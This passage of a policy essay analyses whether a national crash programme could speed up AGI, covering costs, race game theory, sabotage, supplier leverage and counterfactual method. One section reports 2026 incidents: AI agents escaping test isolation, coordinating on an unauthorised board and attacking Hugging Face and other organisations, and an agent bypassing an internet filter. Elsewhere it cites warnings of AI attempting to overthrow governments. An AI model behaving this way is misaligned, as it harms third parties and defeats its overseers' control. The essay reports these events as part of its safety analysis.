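The American economy is 65 times larger than the smallest one here, but that lets it afford training runs for less than five extra years. The dates are optimistic because they leave out the price of the data centre and the experiments before the final run. If those experiments cost nine times as much as the run, in line with OpenAI's use of compute in 2024, each date comes more than two and a half years sooner. Negele and colleagues also mention estimates that a single run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which would price out the smallest country before then.

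There is a threshold, but it rises each year, so whether a country is above it depends on when AGI arrives. Negele and colleagues consider 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AI that can do most economically useful cognitive work. If it arrives around 2030, a middle power such as the United Kingdom might still be able to pay for the decisive training run, but if the trend continues, even the United States could not pay for it by 2040.

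Even if a small country could pay to train a model, it might not gain much. Any government can download GLM-5 for free, and voters on Arena would prefer the best closed model to it only about 57 per cent of the time. A small country could spend half its national income training a model that is no better. It would be no closer to AGI, though it would gain independence, which might matter if developers stopped releasing their weights.

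A government can achieve more with small sums when it isn't trying to lead. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute with £100 million, less than a thousandth of what it would cost to match Amazon for a year, and recruited a team of leading researchers within three months. Negele and colleagues credit such institutions with helping Britain get wide access to test leading American models. The institute also gives British ministers a better idea of how close AGI is.

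### Pooling money and borrowing chips

Middle powers could pass the threshold by working together. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea together produce about $33 trillion a year, slightly more than the United States. They are also home to ASML, Zeiss, and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung. Samsung makes advanced processors as well, so the group might eventually supply most of its own hardware, though it would still rely on American parts in ASML's machines.

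The members would have to agree on who hosts the data centres, who can use the model and who can switch it off. Each would be tempted to let the others pay, especially if it expected to get the results anyway. Europe has built large scientific instruments jointly, and the Commission's plan for a new AI research body is inspired by CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. But sharing is much easier at CERN because it publishes its findings and gives no member a military advantage.

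A single country can move faster if its supplier allows it. Under an agreement with Washington that Negele and colleagues describe, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, as many as Europe plans for all five gigafactories. At about $50,000 for each chip and its share of a data centre, the full 500,000 would cost $25 billion, or 4 per cent of the country's GDP. In return, the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres on a similar scale and to align its security standards with those of the United States. A small, rich country can therefore buy a large computing cluster within a few years, but only while the American government approves of how it uses the cluster.

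## How rivals and suppliers would respond, and what haste would cost

A national sprint for AGI would alarm rival governments, and much of its hardware would have to come from abroad. Other countries would therefore have both reasons and means to respond, but the thought experiment assumes that their behavior stays the same.

### When one sprint leads to another

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses either to develop AGI at its normal pace or to sprint, neglecting safety to go faster. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other a smaller payoff B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one sprints, the other's chance falls to x. If either sprints, both lose an amount c, which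 represents dangers such as losing control of the AI, its misuse, or war.

To see how this works, suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. A country that sprints alone can expect:

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 − c = 80 − c

The careful country can expect 40 − c. The outcome depends on how large the shared danger is:

| Choices | Small danger (c = 10) | Great danger (c = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sprints | 60 each | 60 each |
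| One sprints | Sprinter 70, other 30 | Sprinter 50, other 10 |
| Both sprint | 50 each | 30 each |

When the danger is small, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by sprinting whatever its rival does, so both sprint and get 50, although they could have had 60 by holding back. When the danger is great, the race is a coordination game. Sprinting against a careful rival brings 50 instead of 60, so two careful countries have no reason to change course. But if either expects the other to sprint, it should sprint too, because it will face the danger anyway and will get 30 instead of 10.

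The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 80, or 20, so mutual restraint is stable if the danger is greater than 20. The left side also depends on how much a sprint improves a country's chances. If extra money buys only a small lead, as the estimates for chips and researchers suggest, x might be 0.45. The left side is then only 4, and even a modest danger would make a sprint unattractive. A government convinced that scale alone produces AGI would put x close to zero, and only a danger greater than about 40 would deter it.

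Abraham and colleagues also model a race with repeated rounds and a fixed chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose each round is a year, c is 10, and each country sticks to its choice until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the countries will stay careful if careful development earns them at least 1.1 more a year from ordinary AI than sprinting would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn them at least 10 more a year. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which Levin and Maas also expected. Countries that can change course might deter each other by threatening to sprint in return, but only if each can detect the other's sprint.

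The conclusion that a country should always answer a sprint with a sprint assumes that c stays the same when a second country joins in. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it might rise. In the small-danger case, suppose c rises from 10 to 40 when both countries sprint. Each then gets 20, whereas a country that holds back while its rival sprints gets 30. This is a game of chicken, in which committing first is an advantage. Announcing a national effort could make a rival hold back, but if both countries announce at the same time for this reason, they get the worst outcome.

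*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts with a game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. New weapons, repeated play and the chance of a pre-emptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes shared dangers that accumulate over time. Repeated play can help in Abraham and colleagues' model but does harm in Root's, so neither result is a reliable forecast. In both models, restraint is easier when both governments believe they face the same serious danger.

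### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but fears the other will break it. They start from two assumptions that could motivate an American sprint: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. But if both are true, a rival that sees itself losing has a strong reason to start a war before the race ends. They also argue that a race would undermine liberal democracy and make developers more likely to lose control of the AI. They conclude that the United States can and should cooperate with its rivals.

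Two governments can agree about the dangers of AGI and still not trust each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain one reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

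An all-out national effort would be harder to hide than a military use of AI, because so many chips and leading researchers would move to it. Governments might therefore be able to agree not to launch such efforts even if they could not verify the purpose of each other's models. Such an agreement would be less useful if a breakthrough made AGI possible with far fewer chips.

### What players did in "Two Moonshots"

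*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise about how the US government might react to a Chinese sprint. RAND's Rich Girven describes the participants across the wider series as policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. They play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security, in sessions of about two hours.

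In "Two Moonshots", American intelligence agencies tell players that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Players then learn that a leading American company claims to have crossed a threshold for AGI and wants direct government support.

Players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

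The players needed to know whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. Many of their recommendations would have been reasonable even if the timetable was unrealistic and the claim was false, since they wanted the government to get better at testing such claims. But a government can approve more power plants before it has worked out whether its rival's plan makes sense. The imagined Chinese budget was smaller than the $220 billion that Amazon expects to invest in 2026, so the declared goal and deadline were more alarming than the amount of money. The exercise is weak evidence of what a real president would do, and no evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American sprint.

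### The threat of sabotage

A rival could also try to stop the sprint. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a balance they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would let another gain sole control of superintelligence. Rivals would first try covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and might bomb the other state's data centres as a last resort. In their view, no state would bid for dominance, because each could expect this response. They say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

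Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives the strongest objections. A country's AI industry has hundreds of possible targets, and he thinks neither the United States nor China could hit them all without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to strike, because no clear threshold separates acceptable progress from a dangerous lead. Each would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became well protected against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain.

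Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the two countries promise not to strike each other's AI programmes, while each protects its own and keeps up with the other. His argument is persuasive for ordinary commercial progress, but a sudden national mobilisation could create the alarming moment he doesn't expect.

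A single project would also give an attacker fewer targets. Pooling the country's chips might put the project seven or eight months ahead, but if a rival ruined two 100-day training runs just before they finished, most of that lead would be gone. Cutting the power would do less harm than damage that nobody noticed for weeks, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. Spreading the work over many sites would make the project safer from bombs, but guards and engineers would have more places to protect.

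### Whether suppliers would consent

Suppliers' governments could slow a sprint by refusing export licences, or demand a share of the results in exchange for them. An American project would need processors from Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and new Dutch machines if it wanted more chip factories. These governments depend heavily on the United States for their security, so they would probably bargain rather than refuse outright. But they might hesitate to help build something that would leave them permanently dependent on Washington.

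A refusal would not affect chips that the project already had. In Berg and Ho's three-year budget, purchases in the second and third years supply three-quarters of the computing power. If suppliers stopped deliveries after the first year, the project would have a quarter of the new compute it had planned. At 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tenfold increase in compute, this would cost it:

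log₁₀ 4 × 15 ≈ 9 points

That is about seven months of progress. A country that already had many chips to pool would lose less, and a very short sprint might finish before the refusal had much effect.

China already has to plan around limits on what foreign suppliers can sell it. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own equipment rules in 2023. The United States can also block companies in other countries from selling some products that rely on American technology. These controls delay a rival, but they also give it a reason to develop its own supplies, as China is doing with lithography.

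The most dangerous dependence is on Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Export controls could add to the danger, because if China can't buy Taiwan's best chips, it loses less when the factories stop. China would still have a great deal to lose from a war, including much of its foreign trade.

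### What arriving first would be worth

All these responses depend on how much being first is worth, which in the game is the gap between A and B. People who discuss the thought experiment usually assume that the gap is enormous.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines how an economic lead could become permanent. If AGI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation:

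Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is the starting size of the economy, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose k is 0.001 and two isolated economies start at 30 and 20. After 30 years they are at 300 and 50, so the larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller to six times.

Countries trade, and a group of trading partners can grow like a single large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it unless its share rose above half. Forethought considers such a rise possible, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar change would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

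Other countries could also copy the leader's technology. Forethought expects a lot of copying unless someone prevents it, but does not know how fast. AGI would be most valuable when combined with factories, materials and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and German factories would then build the new robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the copying. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that withholds AI chips from authoritarian rivals. In that case the United States would need its suppliers as partners for many years after it had AGI.

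*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) used 4,000 simulations of two competing economies to study when an early lead lasts. The leader started between three months and two years ahead. In just over half of the simulations, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the economies were heading back towards equality. In the rest, the gap was widening slowly, and the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average.

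These shares depend on the assumptions behind the simulations, so they are not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a lead in AI technology grows by itself, as it might if better AI speeds up AI research. Sytsma drew the lead's growth rate uniformly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the simulations. Roughly 78 per cent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the lead would grow by itself would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at around 13 per cent.

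The length of the head start mattered less. When investment could respond quickly, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent. A sprint that brings AGI a few months sooner therefore only slightly improves the chance of lasting dominance. Dominance also takes time, since even a self-reinforcing lead took about ten years on average to produce a hundredfold gap.

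Sytsma also tested a scenario in which the follower waits until the leader is five times richer before trying to limit the leader's technology, computing hardware and investment. A strong campaign prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases where the lead was not self-reinforcing, but in only 12 per cent of cases where it was. A rival therefore has most reason to act early if it fears a self-reinforcing lead, even though it cannot yet know whether the lead will last.

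The two studies are closer than their headline results suggest. In both, the value of being first depends on whether followers can catch up faster than the leader pulls away. Forethought gives more weight to trade and allies, which Sytsma largely leaves out. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and stays under control. If it does not stay under control, the country that builds it first might be harmed before others are.

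An economic lead would not automatically bring military control either. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or reliably stop those the rival launches, so even a much richer country could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected a rival's AGI to disarm it could still start a war to prevent that.

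### When developers had to stop

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on their own, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had been taking a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated the attack, found that around 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

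Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

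More money would not have let these training runs continue safely. The companies had the chips and the staff, but they were not confident that they could control what they were training. Two weeks is about as much progress as an extra $244 billion a year would buy if the supply elasticity were 0.5. The pauses probably delayed progress by less than that, since other work continued, but a few more incidents could easily cancel out the progress gained from a large state budget.

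A state in a hurry could order its researchers to carry on. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable. A secret state project would face fewer lawsuits and might allow no outside investigation like METR's. Its accidents could also be more dangerous diplomatically. If its AI agents broke into a foreign company, that company's government might reasonably mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

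Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a faster race could be safer if it were also more open. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals can do, so shortening it would leave less time for miscalculation. This is a reasonable case for speed with transparency, but a secret crash programme would lack the transparency.

### Whether money can buy safety

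A rich state could pay for much of what was missing in 2026, such as isolated test networks and independent teams looking for faults. It could also reserve some of its chips for safety research. If it set aside a fifth of them, it would lose:

log₁₀(1 / 0.8) × 15 ≈ 1.5 points

This is about five weeks of progress, a small loss for a country with a lead of seven or eight months. Finding people would be harder, because safety research needs many of the same scarce specialists as the rest of the project.

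Safety spending can also make a race more likely. In the example game, reducing the danger from 30 to 10 turns a coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries then sprint and get 50 each, which is more than the 30 they would get from a dangerous race but less than the 60 they could have got by trusting each other when the danger was greater. A country could still benefit from sharing its safety methods, because it would suffer from a rival's accident too.

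Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, rather than on winning the race. A government could start on this without a rival's agreement, for example by protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Much of the work would be worth doing even if AGI were decades away.

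No budget can guarantee that researchers will find a reliable way to control AGI by a particular date. Some of the evidence that a system can be trusted also takes time to collect. If developers need to watch a system work for six months before they can trust it, ten teams watching ten copies will find more faults than one team, but they will still need six months.

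## What the exercise can and cannot tell policymakers

Nobody can observe a counterfactual to check it. Historians and political scientists face this problem whenever they claim that one event caused another, and they have developed ways to tell careful counterfactuals from careless ones.

### How to judge a counterfactual

The philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the basic difficulty in 1947. Suppose someone says of an unused match, "If I had struck it, it would have lit." That is true only if the match was dry and there was enough oxygen, so the speaker has to keep some facts fixed while changing one. But if the speaker supposes the match was struck and keeps fixed both the oxygen and the fact that the match did not light, it follows that the match must have been wet.

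The speaker may therefore keep only the facts that would still have been true if the match had been struck. Goodman called these facts "cotenable" with the supposition. But to identify them, the speaker has to answer another counterfactual question, and then another. This hardly matters for matches, because people know how they work. Someone who says that tenfold spending would produce AGI in five years, however, is also making assumptions about what Taiwan's chip factories, China's government and America's own companies would do in the meantime.

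Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run experiments can test a causal claim in only two ways. They can imagine the same case without the supposed cause, or they can compare it with other real cases. One case alone is never enough, because it leaves too few degrees of freedom to support a conclusion. Statisticians calculate degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of explanations being tested, minus one. With one case and one explanation, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a conclusion needs at least zero.

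Comparing real cases is not automatically safer than using counterfactuals. If a second cause tends to accompany the first, the analyst may give the first one credit for both. The Manhattan Project and Apollo had huge budgets and succeeded, while Japan's Fifth Generation project and DARPA's programme had small ones and failed to produce thinking machines. Scientists also largely understood the problem when the two successes began, but not when the two failures did. Because budget and understanding rise together, we cannot tell from these four cases which of them mattered. Fearon asks researchers to make their counterfactuals as explicit and defensible as they can, but does not say that either method is always better.

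Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. The AGI thought experiment meets some of them much better than others.

| Criterion | Requirement | How the AGI thought experiment does |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Define the change and the outcome exactly | Badly, until someone defines "everything" and "AGI" |
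| Cotenability | Keep fixed only what could remain true after the change | Badly for an effort on the scale of total war |
| Minimal rewriting | Alter as few known facts as possible | Well at Apollo's share of GDP, badly at half of GDP |
| Fit with theory | Use links that well-supported theories allow | Well for prices, but no theory gives the compute AGI needs |
| Fit with statistics | Use links that match known patterns | Well near today's spending, unknown far above it |
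| Projectability | Use links that also predict something observable | Well, since people can check turbine output and test research teams |

### American growth without railways

Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964) is the best-known counterfactual worked out in numbers. Many historians had called railways indispensable to nineteenth-century American growth. Fogel calculated how much more it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by river, canal and wagon, and called this extra cost the "social saving".

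He added the costs that the low boat rates left out, such as lost cargo, extra wagon journeys to and from the water, and the larger stocks merchants would have needed while canals were frozen. The saving from railways came to about 0.6 per cent of national output for the main farm products travelling between regions, and less than 5 per cent for all freight. The economy would still have grown a great deal without them.

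Fogel assumed that without railways, people would have sent the same goods between the same places. But more farmers would have settled near water, and companies would have dug more canals. His assumption therefore makes railways look more valuable than they were, which strengthens his conclusion that they were not indispensable. Critics replied that canals would have become crowded and more expensive if they had carried all the railways' freight, so his figure might not be an upper bound. Berg and Ho's estimate has the same weakness because it ignores the project's own effect on chip prices.

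Fogel also had a much easier subject. He was removing railroads from an economy with known prices, and the alternative, canals, had been running for decades. Anyone estimating a national AGI effort has to add a technology that nobody has built, at an untried scale of spending.

Gary King and Langche Zeng's *When History Misleads* explains that an estimate for a counterfactual far outside the observed data can depend mostly on the analyst's choice of model. For example, if spending on chips rises by 10 per cent, the quantity bought rises by about 3 per cent at a supply elasticity of 0.5 and by about 7 per cent at an elasticity of 2, a difference that ordinary noise could hide. If spending rises tenfold, the higher elasticity gives more than twice the quantity that the lower one does, and the analyst could not have learned which to expect from observations near today's spending.

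### A country willing to do it would be a different country

The hardest criterion for this thought experiment to meet is cotenability. To imagine the United States putting half its income into AGI, one also has to imagine voters who accept rationing and a government with the power to impose it. The most likely reason for both is a war, or the fear of one. A war with China could cut off chips from Taiwan, and fear of war could also lead China to start its own sprint. So the estimate can't simply raise the American budget and assume that chip deliveries and China's behavior stay as they are today.

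The government would also need a reason to believe that the spending would work. If it had good evidence that AGI was close, companies would probably have much of the same evidence and be close to AGI themselves. A full national effort is therefore most likely when it would save the least time. There are exceptions, since a government might have secret information or might panic, but a government that panicked could easily spend the money on the wrong method.

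An analyst could avoid most of this by supposing a smaller change, in which Congress gives one agency $244 billion a year from 2027 and lets it buy chips but not seize them. That could happen without a war or a new constitution, and the analyst could leave most of today's facts unchanged.

### One worked example

The following calculation is an illustration, with numbers chosen to show how the steps fit together. Suppose that AGI would arrive in ten years without a national effort, and that a country multiplies spending by ten. At supply elasticities of 0.5 and 2, it gets 2.15 or 4.64 times the chips and researchers. Because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, progress speeds up by less than that. Let the pace rise with inputs to the power of 0.5 in the slow case and 0.8 in the fast one:

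Slow case: 2.15^0.5 ≈ 1.47 times the pace

Fast case: 4.64^0.8 ≈ 3.41 times the pace

Finally, suppose that money cannot hasten 30 per cent of the work, perhaps because developers have to wait for new factories or watch a system for months before they trust it. Three of the ten years then stay as they are, and the other seven shrink:

Slow case: 3 + 7/1.47 ≈ 7.8 years

Fast case: 3 + 7/3.41 ≈ 5.1 years

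So the country would have AGI in about eight years, or about five. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Swap the two supply elasticities | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Swap the two exponents for research | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Money cannot hasten 10% of the work | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Money cannot hasten 50% of the work | 8.4 | 6.5 |
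| AGI would otherwise take 4 years | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AGI would otherwise take 14 years | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| Research effort would otherwise triple each year | 9.3 | 8.6 |

The answer depends most on the length of the baseline, which the calculation assumes to be ten years and does not test. Negele and colleagues consider a window of 2030 to 2040 plausible, which roughly corresponds to baselines of four to 14 years. Across that range, the slow case takes from about three years to 11. The calculation estimates only the proportion of time the effort saves, which is about a fifth in the slow case and half in the fast one.

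Even that depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The example treats research effort without the project as constant, whereas Cunningham and colleagues assume that it has been tripling each year. If the tripling continued, companies would reach 4.64 times today's inputs on their own in:

log 4.64 / log 3 ≈ 1.4 years

A project that always had 4.64 times the companies' inputs would therefore stay about 1.4 years ahead of them, and AGI would arrive after 8.6 years instead of 5.1. The exponent for research would then hardly matter. Effort cannot triple every year for a decade, since it would end up 59,000 times as large, and a state couldn't keep spending ten times as much as companies whose budgets grew like that. Actual growth in effort is probably somewhere between zero and tripling every year. But a reader who saw only "about five years" would not know that the estimate depends on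 what is assumed about this growth.

### What a government can use

The exercise is best suited to finding an upper bound, one of the four purposes for which people ask the question. In the example, a country with unlimited money would still need three years. A minister who hears that a rival will have AGI in 18 months can then ask which slow steps the rival has found a way to skip. The bound depends on its conditions, so anyone who quotes it should quote them too.

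The example can also help identify the scarcest input. Raising the supply elasticity from 0.5 to 2 shortens the slow case by about a year and a half, while raising the exponent for research shortens it by about a year. On those numbers, a government might do better to guarantee orders for the makers of turbines and chip machinery than to look for better ways to organise research. This is a good reason to investigate further but a weak reason to spend the money, because the example lumps chips and researchers together, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on how far one can replace the other.

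The exercise can help policymakers recognize whether a rival has started a national project. Heavy spending is a poor sign by itself, since American companies spend over $700 billion a year without one. Evidence that the rival was pooling chips and researchers would be more revealing. Cloud customers might lose access to chips, or well-known researchers from competing companies might all stop publishing and move to the same city. Each of these has innocent explanations, so an analyst should want to see several at once. Even then, the analyst would learn that the rival was trying, but little about whether it would succeed.

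The exercise helps least with the decision to start, because it can estimate what each year saved would cost but not what it would be worth. Investing ten times as much as the four big companies do now would take about $6.6 trillion more a year. Over 7.8 years, that comes to about $51 trillion to save 2.2 years, or about $23 trillion for each year saved. In the fast case, each year saved would cost just under $7 trillion. The value of a year depends on what the country could do with the lead and what else it could have done with the money.

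*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that developing advanced AI early is worth much on its own. Both the benefits of advanced AI and the harms from its accidents and misuse would build up over many years, so the paper compares countries by their accumulated net benefit. Suppose that AI brings each of two countries benefits of 100 a year. The leader starts a year earlier but loses 40 a year to accidents, while the more careful follower loses 20. When the leader has had AI for t years, its net benefit is 60t and the follower's is 80(t − 1). The two are equal after four years, and the follower is ahead from then on.

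That example is also only an illustration, and it leaves out the self-reinforcing lead that appears in many of Sytsma's simulations. Jackson considers futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which damaging accidents are common but survivable. In those futures, a government that gained speed by neglecting safety could lose the race in the long run.

The exercise also cannot show whether the result would be safe, because the calculation is the same whether or not the AGI obeys its developers. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs research on global and emerging risks at RAND, says that a Manhattan-style effort "makes perfect sense" if the only aim is to keep America's lead, but that it might spur China to race. A moratorium would deal with the danger of an AI beyond anyone's control, but might let China get ahead. How fast a nation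 could build AGI concerns only one of the five hard problems he thinks AGI would pose for national security, and he warns against a strategy that solves one at the expense of the rest.

### How people misuse it

The most common mistake is to read an upper bound as a forecast. Berg and Ho's upper bound for an American training run rests on generous assumptions and a start in 2025. People repeating it could easily leave out those conditions and shorten it to "America could have a model 10,000 times bigger than GPT-4 by 2027", and then to "America will".

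An upper bound can do more harm when it describes another country. If American officials mistake the most China could do for what it is doing, they will prepare for an all-out effort that may not exist, and China may respond to their preparations. Officials who plan for the worst are right to consider the maximum, but they should keep it separate from their best guess about what China is doing.

Advocates can also ignore when companies would have built AGI on their own. If a national effort began in 2027 and AGI arrived in 2032, its managers would say the effort had taken five years, but nobody would ever know how much time, if any, it had saved. By then the managers, their critics and the companies would all have a reason to prefer a particular estimate.

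Sceptics make the same kind of error when they dismiss national efforts in general because an extra $244 billion a year might bring only a few weeks of progress. This changes the meaning of "everything", because the estimate doesn't cover an effort ten or 30 times larger, or one that pooled the country's existing chips.

### Plans that do not need the answer

If no calculation can predict when AGI will arrive, a government can look for a plan that works reasonably well whenever it does. RAND published such a strategy, called "Freedom of Action", in September 2026. Matt Chessen explains in *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (RAND, 2026) that a country can lose options by committing too early as well as too late.

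The strategy starts from seven pure approaches, which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter, *Import AI 473* (2026). The closest to a national sprint is dominance, in which the United States leads development and suppresses its competitors. Others include developing safe superintelligence jointly with China, halting development worldwide, with verification, and leaving everything to markets and competition. The bleakest is to build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive if all else failed.

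Which approach is best depends on five things that nobody knows:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a government can suppress AI programmes, at home or abroad

The thought experiment addresses mainly the fourth of these, and only in part, because a country could reach AGI first without gaining a decisive lead. Even a perfect answer to "how far would it get?" would not settle which strategy to choose.

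RAND therefore recommends spending on things that would be useful under several approaches. The government would develop ways to see what AI systems can do and where the computing power is, and tools for verifying agreements in case it ever wants one. It would also reform the security agencies, invest in AI safety and prepare emergency plans. Clark stresses that this would be expensive. He thinks current American policy is mostly the market approach, and likens it to making a car's engine faster while spending nothing on brakes or seat belts. He is not a neutral observer, because his company builds some of the most advanced AI systems, though his criticism also applies to his own industry.

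Mazarr and Agachi (2025) reached a similar position a year earlier in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*. They compared six possible strategies and identified "no-regret steps" that would be worth taking whichever strategy the country chose.

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026) is narrower, since it puts avoiding disaster ahead of winning the race. The name comes from nuclear planning. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack could destroy its nuclear weapons, so in a crisis it might have felt forced to fire first. By the late 1960s, each had enough weapons that would survive an attack, so its leaders could wait. Frelinger and Mueller want leaders to be able to wait in an AI crisis too. If a country's industry and defences can withstand a rival's new capability, its leaders do not have to respond to every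 rumour of a breakthrough within hours.

Frelinger and Mueller compare the period before AGI to going down unmapped rapids, where a crew has little control over the current and mostly tries to keep the boat upright. This directly challenges the thought experiment's assumption that a government can greatly change how fast AI develops. They do not propose slowing the race, and they say most of their argument applies under any definition of AGI. Their plan therefore does not depend on controlling the pace of AI or on a particular definition of AGI, two of the assumptions that most affect the answer.

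### When keeping options open means acting too late

One objection is that some options expire. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to show how this could happen to an agreement on restraint. Countries keep such an agreement partly because they expect to be punished if caught cheating. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains to punish cheaters, so the threat weakens. A government that seeks an agreement only once AGI is obviously near may find that checking compliance no longer deters cheating.

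Preparation also takes time. A country cannot prove to a rival that it is complying if it does not know what its own companies are doing. RAND therefore recommends compute registries, licences, data centre audits and accident reports, all of which have to be in place before the talks can succeed. If such a system takes three years to build and clear warning comes two years before AGI, the government has to start at least a year before the warning or lose the option.

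Paul Christiano, who until 2026 was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks there may already be very little time left. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) sets out his lectures, in which he argues that AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later if they need to. If he is right, the danger could arrive while agencies following a strategy of patient preparation are still hiring. Many people think his timetable is too short, but his argument does not depend on being certain of it, because the means to stop take time to build and must be ready before anyone needs them.

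Defenders of the flexible strategies can fairly reply that they are not proposing to wait. RAND warns against delay as well as haste, and another of its papers, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026), argues that the present wait-and-see policy has failed to prepare society for AI. The practical danger is that a government can announce that it is keeping its options open, fund none of them, and look prudent for years, because there is no particular date on which it visibly fails.

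A government could guard against this by listing how long each of its options takes to prepare, and paying first for those that take longest or expire soonest. By that test, a compute registry and ways of verifying an agreement come well before a decision about a crash programme. So do contracts for turbines and chip machinery, which take years to fill and which the country could probably resell if it never started a national project. But the contracts would also make a later crash programme faster, and a rival that noticed them might reasonably question their purpose.
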